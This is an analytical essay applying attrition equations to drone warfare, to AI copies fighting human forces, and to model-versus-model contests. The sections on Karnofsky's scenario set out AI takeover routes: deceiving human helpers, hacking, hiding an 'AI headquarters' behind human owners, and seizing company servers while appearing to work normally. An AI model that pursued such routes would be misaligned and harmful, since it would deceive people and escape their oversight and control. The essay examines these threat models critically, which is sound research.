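The defenders' stock of interceptors sets a similar limit over a longer campaign. Hamilton and Ochmanek (2020), in *Operating Low-Cost, Reusable Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Contested Environments*, proposed a mesh of cheap drones that would keep working under fire until the enemy ran out of missiles. Ukraine faces a version of this problem when Russia attacks it with Iranian-designed Shahed drones. Ukraine shoots down a high percentage of them, but Horowitz and Schwartz think a success rate of 10 or 20 per cent is enough to make the attacks affordable. At an illustrative $50,000 per drone, each hit costs Russia $250,000 to $500,000, while an American air-launched cruise missile can cost $2 million.

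In their view, shooting down such drones with million-dollar missiles is a losing strategy over time. That depends partly on what the missile protects. A defender who spends $1 million to protect a power station worth far more has still made a good trade, as long as he has missiles left for the next attack. Cheaper interceptors would improve the trade. In November 2025, NATO demonstrated one such system in Poland, the AI-powered Merops, which uses drones to intercept other drones. If an interceptor costs as much as its target and succeeds half the time, the defender spends two dollars for each dollar of drones destroyed, compared with twenty for a million-dollar missile that never misses a $50,000 drone. Since each interceptor can destroy only one drone, the contest resembles a series of duels, and each side's strength is roughly proportional to its numbers.

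Conditions at the front also limit how far lessons from the war apply to air combat elsewhere. Defense.info's *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force* accepts the analyst Michael O'Hanlon's view that Ukraine has revolutionised the close fight, with mass-produced drones replacing artillery and almost nothing able to move unseen along a static 600-mile front. But the article distinguishes this from a revolution in how to design a whole force. Small drones that fly a few miles from a trench cannot simply take on the same role over the Pacific.

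Even in land war, numbers may work differently than Lanchester imagined. In *The Art of Swarming*, Jensen (2026) finds that cheap sensors and long-range weapons have made it deadly to gather forces in one place, but argues that swarms could restore the offensive if commanders have a clear plan for using them. Drones can attack the same enemies from separate places, so an army may be able to concentrate its fire without first gathering its troops where the enemy can detect them.

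### Why some costly weapons survive

Horowitz and Schwartz want the United States to buy more cheap weapons, but they reject a complete switch. Submarines and stealthy aircraft can survive even against large numbers of accurate weapons, because an enemy must find them before hitting them. In Lanchester's terms, stealth reduces the drones' effectiveness. If stealth leaves each drone with a target only a tenth of the time, a crewed aircraft's quality ratio rises from 9 to 90. Under the square law, the enemy then needs about 950 drones to match 100 such aircraft, instead of 300. At RAND's price ratio, 950 drones cost twice as much as the crewed force, while 300 cost about a third less than it.

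According to ScienceBlog, the RAND team expects AI to help forces hide by coordinating decoys, false radio traffic and movements timed to avoid satellites. Combining data from many sensors into a single picture is NP-hard, so more computing power doesn't guarantee an answer in time. If targets become difficult to find, aimed fire becomes difficult too, and the case for the square law weakens. The team recommends both mass and deception, but mass is worth less if the enemy is also good at deception.

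Decoys add numbers of a kind. If the enemy can't tell them from real aircraft and they are equally hard to hit, the earlier rule for mixed forces applies, with the decoys' effectiveness set at zero. For G aircraft and D decoys, fighting strength is

g × G × (G + D).

Adding one decoy per aircraft doubles fighting strength. With a quality ratio of nine, 100 crewed aircraft would need about 145 decoys to match 470 drones under the square law. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the price of a convincing decoy. The drone side can use decoys too, so the advantage goes to the side that can imitate its own aircraft more cheaply.

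Cheap and costly weapons can also be used together. Horowitz and Schwartz suggest using large numbers of cheap drones to overwhelm an enemy's defences and expensive, stealthy weapons to destroy the main target. In the salvo example, the first 80 drones accomplish nothing on their own, but they use up the interceptors, so a single advanced missile can then get through. Counting drones lost and targets hit would wrongly credit that success to the missile alone.

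Better weapons can also be useful without a battle. Horowitz and Schwartz compared countries' capabilities in eight technologies, including submarines, bombers and satellites, and concluded that the American lead had probably deterred some rivals from competing on the same terms. Those rivals turned to other methods, some of which involved cheap drones.

Cheap weapons are easier to copy, so an advantage in numbers may last only until the other side expands its factories. *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) argues that large quantities of cheap drones could help the United States defeat a major power that has a larger force. But that power can buy drones too. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) notes that China is mobilising its industry and technology for military power, while the US military still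 faces eight bottlenecks in adopting AI.

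## Many AI copies against human forces

Unlike an air force that wants more drones, an AI developer that wants more copies of a trained model needs only the computers to run them. Some people therefore worry that AI systems could defeat humanity by force of numbers. Earlier arguments about such a conflict had mostly assumed AI systems far more intelligent than people. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that roughly human ability might be enough. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, he imagines systems about as capable as a person working remotely by computer. He leaves aside why they would turn against people and considers what would happen if they did so together. He thinks they could win because they could soon rival humanity in numbers and resources.

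### How many copies the computers could run

Training a model takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ per second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year. That number is about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves.

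He adapted both figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, for a scenario in which such a system arrives around 2036. His running cost is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. Her estimate would give 30 million copies instead of 300 million. His training figure is about ten times the computation that the report expects to be available by 2036. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky, estimates that this training would have cost about $10 trillion at 2021 prices, a tenth of the world's yearly output. For a later arrival date, he would assume a larger training run, which would raise the number of copies.

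Early estimates for real systems were much lower. *Counting AGIs* cites an estimate that OpenAI could run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 in parallel, each producing ten words per second. *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates that around 200,000 instances of GPT-5 were running in August 2025.

*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, by the research group Epoch AI, counts human-equivalent workers instead. It starts from an estimate that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so GPT-5's output would equal the thinking of 80 million people. But GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a programming task that takes a person an hour, and on that basis it did the work of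 2.4 million to 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two methods into an estimate of 7 million, which covers only tasks that GPT-5 could do.

The two figures for GPT-5 are hard to reconcile if an instance handles one conversation at a time. Each of 200,000 instances would have to write about 1,100 tokens per second to produce 19 trillion tokens a day. Either there were more instances, or each served many conversations at once.

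Li and Bye (2026) made a newer estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. They calculated how many agents, meaning continuously running sessions of a model, could run on the chips that manufacturers can build with the memory shipped from 2025 through 2027. The most capable current models could run as 33 million to 171 million agents at once, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Because agents don't take nights or weekends off, they would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. A cheaper Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, could run as about 1.9 billion agents. Forecasts for single companies are lower. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6 per cent of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person.

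| Source | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes | Copies that the training computation could run for a year, around 2036 | About 300 million |
| If Anyone Builds It | GPT-5 instances running in August 2025 | About 200,000 |
| Epoch AI | Human-equivalent workers at OpenAI in late 2025 | 7 million (90% interval: 400,000 to 300 million) |
| AI 2027 | Copies at 50 times human speed in one company, end of 2027 | About 1 million |
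| Li and Bye | Agents on all chips from 2025–2027, cheaper model | About 1.9 billion |
| Epoch AI | The same, most capable models | 33–171 million |

The world may therefore have enough chips for Karnofsky's numbers well before 2036. But those chips belong to many owners, who also use them for training and other work. A fifth of them could run 7 million to 34 million of the most capable agents. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing power in 2025.

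The result also depends on which people the copies fight. Against the whole working-age population of 5 billion, 300 million AI units would need a quality ratio of about 280 under the square law. Against 20 million soldiers, the AI units would have a numerical advantage of fifteen to one.

### Bodies and off switches

Programs have no bodies, and people hold the weapons, factories and power switches, but Karnofsky argues that people will probably give AI systems access to the physical world because it is profitable. He expects companies to use them in high-level decisions and perhaps to operate cars, robots and military drones. The systems could also earn money, recruit or deceive human helpers, and break into computers. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. *If Anyone Builds It* adds that AI could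 use existing robots to build better robot factories, so it would not have to build an industry from nothing.

Karnofsky accepts that people could greatly reduce the number of copies by attacking or shutting down the few sites that hold most servers. The AI systems would therefore need what he calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they can safely run servers and build weapons. Human allies could officially own it, making it hard for the authorities to recognise. The systems might instead take over a company's servers while appearing to do their usual work. He thinks a large population of AI systems would probably find a way, but he has no evidence that any of these methods would work. The comparison with another planet also assumes that people keep the connection open. His point about profit is stronger, because disconnecting AI systems would be very expensive once the economy depended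 on them.

*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* raises several practical difficulties. A new product has to be designed, tested, manufactured and often approved by regulators, and more researchers can't speed up all of these steps. Someone also has to organise the new workers. A million drones watching a city might be fairly easy to manage, but even 1,000 office workers need careful organisation to do things in the right order and stay out of each other's way. The first developer might have human-level AI to itself for only six months to two years, and a rival state might attack before that period ends.

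The same rivalry could also help the AI systems. Governments might build research sites with their own power supply and protection against missiles, which would make good headquarters for the AI systems. According to the essay, an AI takeover is plausible but probably does not depend on hundreds of millions of copies.

### What to count as an AI unit

Another reason for that doubt is that copies may be the wrong units to count. A running program neither inflicts nor suffers losses until it controls machines, weapons or people, so the number in the equations may be that of robots, seized weapons or human helpers. By that count, 100 million copies sharing a million robots would have a million units, and one copy steering fifty drones would have fifty, because the enemy must shoot down each drone separately.

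Deleting a copy causes no lasting loss if another computer can start an identical one. Destroying a data centre does cause lasting loss, and it removes everything running there at once. If ten million copies run in ten data centres, the enemy has ten targets. Adding another million copies to the same buildings doesn't spread the enemy's fire, as adding separate units would.

For this reason, thinking speed doesn't convert directly into numbers either. If a million copies each think 50 times as fast as a person, together they can do as much thinking as 50 million people. Suppose each copy controlled one robot, and its speed made the robot fire 50 times as effectively as a soldier. Under the square law, the million robots would match only about 7 million soldiers, since the square root of 50 is about 7.

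Copies without a robot to control can still help by planning, finding targets or designing better weapons. This makes the robots more effective without adding to their number, and the gain may be small. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) argues that more agents in parallel solve many problems faster but help much less with solving harder ones. He also reports that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens per researcher while running only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. If military planning worked the same way, 124 times as much AI work on the same robots would raise their quality ratio by 60 per cent. Under the square law, that has the same effect as 26 per cent more robots.

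This comparison is rough because the number of experiments also depends on factors besides AI work, such as the computing power each experiment needs. Large groups of agents can also achieve a great deal on some problems. According to the introduction to Naam's essay, many people credit such a group with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. A similar success in weapons design could matter far more than a modest improvement in planning.

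An AI system that takes over enemy weapons by hacking them adds to its own numbers and reduces the enemy's. Suppose that 50 AI-run drones face 100 equally good ones under human control. Under the square law, the AI side has a quarter of the enemy's fighting strength. If it seizes 25 of the enemy's drones, each side has 75 and their strengths are equal. To match the enemy by building drones instead, the AI side would need 50 new ones.

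### A million machines against 20 million troops

AI systems may also be outnumbered, since robots are much harder to multiply than programs. Suppose one million AI-run machines face 20 million troops. By the break-even rule, the machines need a quality ratio of 20 raised to the numbers exponent. The last column gives the number of machines that would match the troops if the quality ratio were nine, which is RAND's estimate of the largest likely advantage of one modern aircraft over another.

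| Numbers exponent | Quality ratio a million machines need | Equal improvement in firepower and survival | Machines needed at a quality ratio of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 20 times each | 6.7 million |
| 1.5 | 89 | 9.5 times each | 4.6 million |
| 1 | 20 | 4.5 times each | 2.2 million |

The ratio could exceed nine here, because RAND's figure compares aircraft built by powers with similar technology. An armoured machine could have a much larger advantage over a soldier with a rifle, but soldiers also have tanks, artillery and aircraft, which could destroy machines that rifles cannot damage. The machines might need less of an advantage if most of the troops couldn't reach them early in the fight, as with a small force among plentiful targets.

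A more capable side may avoid a battle of attrition altogether, for example by disabling its enemy's communications or persuading its leaders to surrender.

### Whether the copies would act together

Under the square law, a large force gets the full advantage of its numbers only if its members fight together. If a tenth of a machine force turns on people and the rest does nothing, that tenth has a hundredth of the fighting strength of the whole force. Karnofsky's argument therefore depends heavily on coordination, which he assumes from the start. He argues that a balance of power among AI systems owned by different companies and governments would not protect people if the systems shared goals that conflict with human ones and were willing to cooperate. He thinks they could stay in touch through something as simple as email, and compares the danger to a revolution, in which people can go from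 peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance of winning together.

This explains how AI systems could coordinate, but not why systems from different developers would want the same thing. The case is stronger for copies of one model. *Wouldn't humans triumph over a rogue AI* suggests that they might be capable of superrational cooperation. Each copy would know that the others reason exactly as it does and expect them to make the same choice, so it could cooperate without an agreement or a threat. But copies with different instructions and information may still choose differently. *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges that today's fleets of instances don't all work together, although companies already use groups of agents on a shared task.

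People have trouble acting together too. Suppose the 20 million troops belong to twenty countries with a million each, and the machines can fight these armies one after another. The machines then need a quality ratio of 20 instead of 400, by the square-law rule for divided forces. Military alliances would make this harder, while wars between the countries would make it easier.

### Growth during the fight

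The equations for aimed fire assume that no reinforcements arrive. To include copying, suppose that Red adds new units in proportion to the number it already has, at a rate ρ (the Greek letter rho). The equations become

dR/dt = ρR − gG and dG/dt = −rR.

If x is the number of Reds per Green, these two rates make x change at the rate

rx² + ρx − g.

When this is positive, x rises and keeps rising until Green has nobody left. When it is negative, x falls until Red has nobody left. Setting it to zero gives the break-even point, so Red wins if

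R/G > (√(ρ² + 4rg) − ρ) / (2r).

If r is 1 and g is 16, each Green is sixteen times as effective as a Red. Without growth, Red needs more than four units for each Green, as under the ordinary square law. With ρ at 6, it needs more than two. For example, if Red starts with 200 units and Green with 100, Red initially loses units at a rate of 1,600 per unit of time and gains them at 1,200, for a net loss of 400, while Green loses 200. Both sides shrink at the same percentage rate, so the ratio stays at two to one. With a few more Reds at the start, the ratio would move steadily in Red's favour.

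A growth rate of 6 is extremely fast compared with the fighting. If the unit of time is a month, Red would double every three and a half days if it took no losses. The table gives the number of Reds needed to break even against 100 Greens at various growth rates.

| Growth rate per month | Doubling time without losses | Reds needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No growth | 400 |
| 0.13 | 5.5 months | 394 |
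| 1.5 | 14 days | 332 |
| 6 | 3.5 days | 200 |
| 15 | 1.4 days | 100 |

The second row is close to the recent growth in the world's capacity to run AI agents, which Li found rose 4.6-fold in a year (*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Even if a robot army could grow that fast, it would gain almost nothing in a battle this fast. Growth helps much more in a long war. If each unit took a year to do the damage that it does here in a month, the break-even number would fall from 400 to 331.

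Growth in proportion to a force's size makes sense for machines that build or seize other machines. A factory, by contrast, delivers about the same number each month however many are in the field. If it delivers F machines a month, Red's equation is

dR/dt = F − gG.

The factory makes up for the losses that F/g Greens inflict. The break-even number follows from the square law with those Greens subtracted:

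R = √(g/r) × (G − F/g).

In the same example, a factory that delivers 800 machines a month replaces them as fast as 50 Greens can destroy them, so Red needs 200 machines at the start instead of 400. At 1,600 a month, the factory keeps up with 100 Greens, and Red can start with none. This assumes that new machines join the fight as soon as they leave the factory and that Green cannot attack it. If Green destroys the factory when the fight begins, Red needs 400 machines again. The human side's factories and recruits can be added to its own equation in the same way.

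### Chips, power and factories

Software can spread much faster than machines, but only while there are spare computers to run it. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that an AI population can grow in minutes by as much as a human population does in centuries. Once the available computers are full, the number of copies can grow only as people or machines add chips or reduce the computing power each copy needs. Computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold in the year in which Li found 4.6-fold growth in the capacity to run agents, so reducing the computing power per copy has contributed a lot recently.

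Growth in chips may already be slowing. Total computing capacity has risen about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. But Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the amount added each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, growth in the total will eventually slow to about 2.5-fold a year too.

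Chip makers cannot easily speed this up, because they need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging to join it to the processors. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* finds that four chip designers used more than 90 per cent of the world's supply of both in 2025, measured by value. AI chip makers can therefore take little more from other industries, and most further growth has to come from new plants. Money could also become a limit, as investment in AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that a faster build-up would require dramatic economic changes.

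The chips also need buildings and electricity. OpenAI's computing fleet grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. That is enough power for about 1.5 million average American homes. Large data centres are hard to hide, and an enemy can stop the copies inside by cutting the power, without reaching the servers. Copies spread across many small sites would be harder to find, but each site could run fewer of them.

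These figures don't measure how fast a robot army could grow. A robot needs motors, batteries and a body as well as a chip, and most designs need several rounds of testing before a factory can mass-produce them. AI systems could shorten some of this work through better designs and simulations. They could also convert existing vehicles and drones, which would be much faster than building new ones.

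## Many weaker AI systems against a few stronger ones

When AI systems compete, both sides may run on the same kind of chips. Whoever owns the chips has to choose between many copies of a small model and a few copies of a large one. By the fixed-budget rule, a large model that needs ten times as much computing power has to be 100 times as effective to match the small models under the square law, and ten times as effective under the linear law.

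### What the same money buys

The price gap between small and large models can be much wider than ten to one. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's most capable public model for technical work at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists the company's small model at $0.10 and $0.50, one-eightieth as much.

A budget of $400 therefore pays for 10 million output tokens from the large model or 800 million from the small one. If all copies write equally fast, the choice is between 10 large copies and 800 small ones. For the two sides to be evenly matched under the square law, each large copy has to be 6,400 times as effective as a small one, because 800² is 640,000 and 10² is 100. Under the linear law, it has to be 80 times as effective.

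The ratio depends on the models and the job. Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much when the prompt is longer than 100,000 tokens. In a September blog post, Willison (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 100 times the price of its GPT-6 Luna. The last row of the table compares the cost of a whole task instead of a token. *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude 4.5 Haiku*, by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, puts the cost per task at $2.37 for an older Fable on a low effort setting and $0.21 for an older Haiku.

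| Large model against small model | Cost ratio | Quality ratio needed, square law | Quality ratio needed, linear law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 against Haiku 5.5, short prompts | 80 | 6,400 | 80 |
| Fable 5.2 against Haiku 5.5, long prompts | 16 | 256 | 16 |
| GPT-6 Astra against GPT-6 Luna | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Fable 5.1 against Haiku 4.5, per task | 11 | 127 | 11 |

Token prices are only a rough guide to running costs, because they include the developer's profit and a large model may write more tokens. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, Fable 5.2 wrote 275 million tokens over the firm's whole set of tests at its highest effort setting, while the median for comparable models was 73 million. If a small model needed only the median amount, the large one's output would cost about 300 times as much, instead of 80 times.

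It is harder to say how much more effective the large model is. Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one index. Fable 5.1 scored 53 at its highest effort and Haiku 4.5 scored 17, but that doesn't make Fable three times as effective, because the ratio depends on how hard the problems are. If a small model solves 1% of hard problems and a large one solves 50%, the quality ratio on those problems is 50. On easy problems that both always solve, the ratio is 1, so paying 80 times as much for the large model is a waste.

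### A game of theft

An online essay from 2024 models a conflict between AI systems as a game in which they steal from each other's owners. The owners, Alice and Bob, hold coins, which stand for anything valuable that software can control. Alice has N simple AIs, and each steals one coin per turn with probability p. Bob has a single advanced AI that steals C coins with probability q. On average Alice gains Np coins per turn from theft and Bob gains Cq, so they break even when

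Np = Cq.

If p is 0.1, q is 0.5 and C is 160, Bob's AI steals 80 coins per turn on average, the same as 800 simple AIs combined.

This formula covers a single turn and leaves out how long each force lasts, so numbers count only once, as under the linear law. The essay mentions that a player who has lost most of his coins may be unable to pay for all his AIs on the next turn. But its formula leaves out running costs, which the essay describes as its main problem.

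To include running costs, suppose that both players spend their coins on running AIs, so that each coin Alice holds removes r of Bob's coins per turn and each of Bob's removes g of hers. If the stolen coins are useless to the thief, these are the equations for aimed fire, with coins as the units. When the budgets are equal, the players break even at r = g. An AI that costs 80 times as much to run then needs to steal only 80 times as many coins, not 6,400 times as many. The other factor of 80 comes from survival, because Alice has to take 80 times as many coins to shut the large AI down. The large AI has this advantage only if it loses capacity gradually, and not if losing any one of its computers stops it completely.

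Now suppose that the thief keeps the coins. If Alice has R coins and Bob has G, the rates of change are

dR/dt = rR − gG and dG/dt = gG − rR.

When the thief keeps stolen coins, Alice's stock grows if her number of coins times their effectiveness is larger than the same product for Bob, and it then keeps growing until Bob has nothing left. This is the linear law, even though every AI can attack every other. If Alice starts with 2,000 coins and Bob with 1,000, Bob's coins have to be twice as effective as hers to match her. They would have to be four times as effective if stolen coins were useless to the thief. Keeping the coins helps the smaller, more effective side because each one adds a larger percentage to a small budget.

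Luck also affects the two players differently. In the example with 800 simple AIs, Alice's total is usually within 17 coins of 80, while Bob gets either 160 or nothing. According to the essay, the side with a few advanced AIs might cripple its opponent in one lucky opening strike, while the side with many simple ones can attack many targets at once and wear its opponent down. The essay concludes that neither choice is always better and that a mixture may be best. The game has no hidden information. If it did, advanced AIs would probably do better, according to the essay, because they could set complicated traps, though simple ones would still be useful as scouts.

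### Why Elo ratings do not add up

The game rates each AI's intelligence on the Elo scale, which chess players use, and adds the ratings of AIs that cooperate. That addition is a mistake. On the Elo scale, a player who is D points ahead of an opponent has odds of winning of

10^(D/400) to 1.

A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 800 means a hundred to one. Adding points therefore multiplies the odds. Suppose two AIs rated 1,500 face one rated 2,500. Either alone would win about once in 300 contests. If their ratings were added, they would have 3,000 points and would win 95 per cent of the time.

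The answer also changes with the starting point of the scale, which is arbitrary. If every rating were 1,000 points lower, the odds in one-on-one contests would stay the same, because they depend only on the gaps between ratings. But the pair would have a total of 1,000 points against 1,500 and would win 5 per cent of the time.

To include cooperation properly, one has to work with odds and convert them back to points at the end. If the odds of winning are proportional to fighting strength, N equally good AIs are worth

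400 × α × log₁₀ N

points more than one of them, where α is the numbers exponent.

| AIs working together | Points gained, square law | Points gained, linear law | Points gained by adding ratings of 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 241 | 120 | 1,500 |
| 10 | 800 | 400 | 13,500 |
| 80 | 1,522 | 761 | 118,500 |

At a price ratio of 80, the large model must be rated 1,522 points above the small one under the square law and 761 points under the linear law. Gaps between leading models are much smaller. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Anthropic reports a rating of 1,785 for Fable 5.2 and 1,569 for GPT-6 Astra. Two copies of GPT-6 Astra would more than close this 216-point gap under the square law, but would close only about half of it under the linear law.

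The linear figure is more plausible for a contest in which the best answer wins. If ten copies and one equally good rival each make an independent attempt, each of the 11 attempts is equally likely to be the best. The ten copies therefore win with odds of ten to one, a gain of exactly 400 points. They get this full gain only if someone can tell which of their ten attempts is best and submit it.

But in a long battle, both figures are too low. When 200 ordinary units fight 100 with a quality ratio of 3, the fighting strengths are 4 to 3. If the odds of winning matched that ratio, the larger side would have a 57 per cent chance. In the random model used earlier for small fights, it wins 98 per cent of the time, because luck averages out.

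### When one success is enough

Many digital contests have no attrition at all. Someone who wants to break into a computer, guess a password or find a proof needs to succeed only once, and a failed attempt may cost nothing but computing time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 63 per cent if p is 0.001 but 0.1 per cent if p is 0.000001. For an even chance, the copies need about 700 attempts in the first case and 700,000 in the second.

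If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is close to N times p as long as that chance is small. Numbers and quality then count equally, as under the linear law. As success becomes more likely, each extra attempt adds less. At a price ratio of 80, 80 attempts by the small model cost as much as one by the large model. If the large model succeeds half the time, the small model does better only if its 80 attempts have a more than 50% chance of producing at least one success.

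| Small model's chance per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 80 attempts |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 55% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% |

The small model is the better buy only if at least about one in 116 of its attempts succeeds. This threshold also assumes that failures have no consequences. If a failed break-in alerts the defender, who then closes the gap, the attacker may get only two or three attempts instead of 80, and a single good attempt becomes much more valuable.

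The attempts may also fail for the same reason. Suppose that a small model has an even chance of solving a tenth of all problems on each attempt, and no chance of solving the rest. Its average success rate is 5 per cent. If every problem had an independent 5 per cent chance of being solved on each attempt, 100 attempts would solve about 99 per cent of problems. But this model can never solve more than a tenth of them, and it solves nearly all of that tenth within ten attempts. Someone who measures only the average success rate can therefore greatly overestimate what more copies will achieve.

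### Copies with the same weakness

Soldiers differ, so a trick that fools one may not fool the next. Copies of a model all have the same weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so an input that disables one may disable all of them. Suppose each of 800 copies has a 10 per cent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, about 80 copies will fail and the force will keep 81 per cent of its fighting strength under the square law. If the copies instead share a weakness that the enemy has a 10 per cent chance of finding, there is a 10 per cent chance that all 800 fail together and a 90 per cent chance that none do. On average 720 copies survive in both cases, but when the weakness is shared, adding more copies does not reduce the chance of losing the whole force.

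Ten copies of a large model have the same problem, so a shared weakness alone is not a reason to prefer quality over numbers. It only removes an advantage that 800 independent units would have had. Identical copies are also easier to repair, because an owner who finds the flaw first can fix them all with one update.

Different models often make the same mistakes, so using several of them may reduce the risk less than if their weaknesses were unrelated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 2,485 pairs of models on HELM, a public collection of test results. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. On a question with three wrong options, two models choosing among them at random would agree 33 per cent of the time. Models from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs.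 Agreement was also higher among more accurate models, so a force of strong models from rival companies may be less varied than it looks.

A much smaller test gives similar evidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined the answers of four models from OpenAI and Anthropic to 46 difficult science questions. All four got six of the questions wrong. Even if each model had missed half the questions, unrelated errors would have produced only about three such cases. Some overlap is unsurprising because the same questions are hard for every model, and a few questions may have been faulty. The models also tended to be confident in the wrong answers they shared. In at least one comparison between models from the two companies, the tendency to choose the same wrong option could be due to chance, because there were so few questions.

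Shared errors limit what a large group can gain by pooling its answers. If 101 copies are each right 60 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 98 per cent of the time. If they all make the same errors, the vote is right 60 per cent of the time, like a single copy. In between, suppose the copies estimate a quantity and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average of N such estimates is as accurate as that of

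N / (1 + 0.3(N − 1))

independent ones. For ten copies this is 2.7, and for 800 it is 3.3. More copies cannot raise it further.

These studies measured wrong answers to test questions, not security flaws. Two models may share a misconception about chemistry but need different inputs to disable them. The results are therefore good evidence that adding copies adds less variety than one would expect from their number, but weaker evidence that one attack would work on models from different companies.

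### Teams of agents

When a job requires agents to work together, adding more can improve or worsen the results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team on six sets of tasks. The computing budget was fixed, so a larger team left each agent with fewer tokens. Compared with a single agent, teams did anywhere from 81 per cent better to 70 per cent worse. Teams without a central coordinator did 9 per cent better at navigating websites, where agents can explore in different directions. On planning tasks, in which each step has to fit the ones before it, every kind of team did worse, by 39 to 70 per cent.

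This is partly because agents use tokens to keep each other informed. When a single agent already does well, this overhead outweighs the benefit of working as a team. Mistakes can also spread from one agent to the next unless some step in the process catches them. But the features the study measured, such as the number of messages and how repetitive they were, predicted only 37 per cent of the variation in performance, so they are not yet a reliable guide to whether a particular team will work.

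*Silo-Bench* (2026) isolates the effect of dividing information among agents. Each agent gets only part of the data for a problem and has to obtain the rest from the others, and the team is compared with a single agent that has all the data. Teams of two lost 15 to 49 per cent of the single agent's success rate. On the two harder levels, teams of 50 lost 80 to 100 per cent, so if a single agent solved 80 per cent of the problems at those levels, a team of 50 would solve at most 16 per cent. A single agent's success rate was only about 15 percentage points lower at the hardest level than at the easiest, so the tasks themselves were not much harder. As teams grew, the agents communicated more sparsely, even though they needed to exchange more information.

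*Silo-Bench* is a severe test for a team because one agent could have handled all the data alone. It measures what the team loses by dividing the information, but the team has no chance to gain by dividing a job too large for one agent. The results are therefore weak evidence about work such as searching thousands of separate files.

Copies of a single model can also hinder each other when they are all given the same problem. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that performance often rises at first as agents correct one another, then falls as they repeat themselves and pursue conflicting lines of reasoning. In logic and abstract algebra, adding agents only lowered performance. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, fell by 27 per cent when the number of agents rose from one to eight. On questions of fact, larger teams sometimes recovered part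 of the performance that smaller teams had lost.

The number of tokens these teams used grew with the square of their size. If every agent exchanges messages with every other, eight agents form 28 pairs and 800 form 319,600. If a team's cost also grows with the square of its size, a large model that costs as much as 80 separate small ones costs the same as a team of about nine. To match that team, the large model needs to be 80 times as effective as a small one under the square law, instead of 6,400 times, and about nine times as effective under the linear law.

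In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents could help each other without losing anything themselves. Doubling their number from 10 to 20 increased total tasks completed for most models, but nearly all became less efficient. By the paper's measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro's efficiency fell from 99.8 to 73.2 per cent and o3-mini's from 95.4 to 46.8 per cent. If output per agent fell in the same proportion, twice as many agents would complete 47 per cent more tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2 per cent fewer with o3-mini. Both results are far below the doubling that independent workers would achieve, and even further below the fourfold gain in fighting strength under the square law.

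Better organisation can avoid some of these problems. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that the efficiency of unstructured teams does not change in proportion to their size, and that a fixed pattern of communication can limit the overhead while agents still specialise and work in parallel. If 799 agents communicate only with one leader, the team needs 799 links instead of the 319,600 needed to connect every pair. The leader may then become a bottleneck, and an enemy who disables it could stop the whole team.

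Newer models also seem to be better at leading. Llama 3.1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro are all well behind the best models of late 2026. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 coordinated hundreds of subagents, and sometimes more than a thousand, in the company's tests on engineering work lasting days. The number of subagents doesn't measure how much each one contributed, but a leader that could not manage them would probably not have kept such work going.

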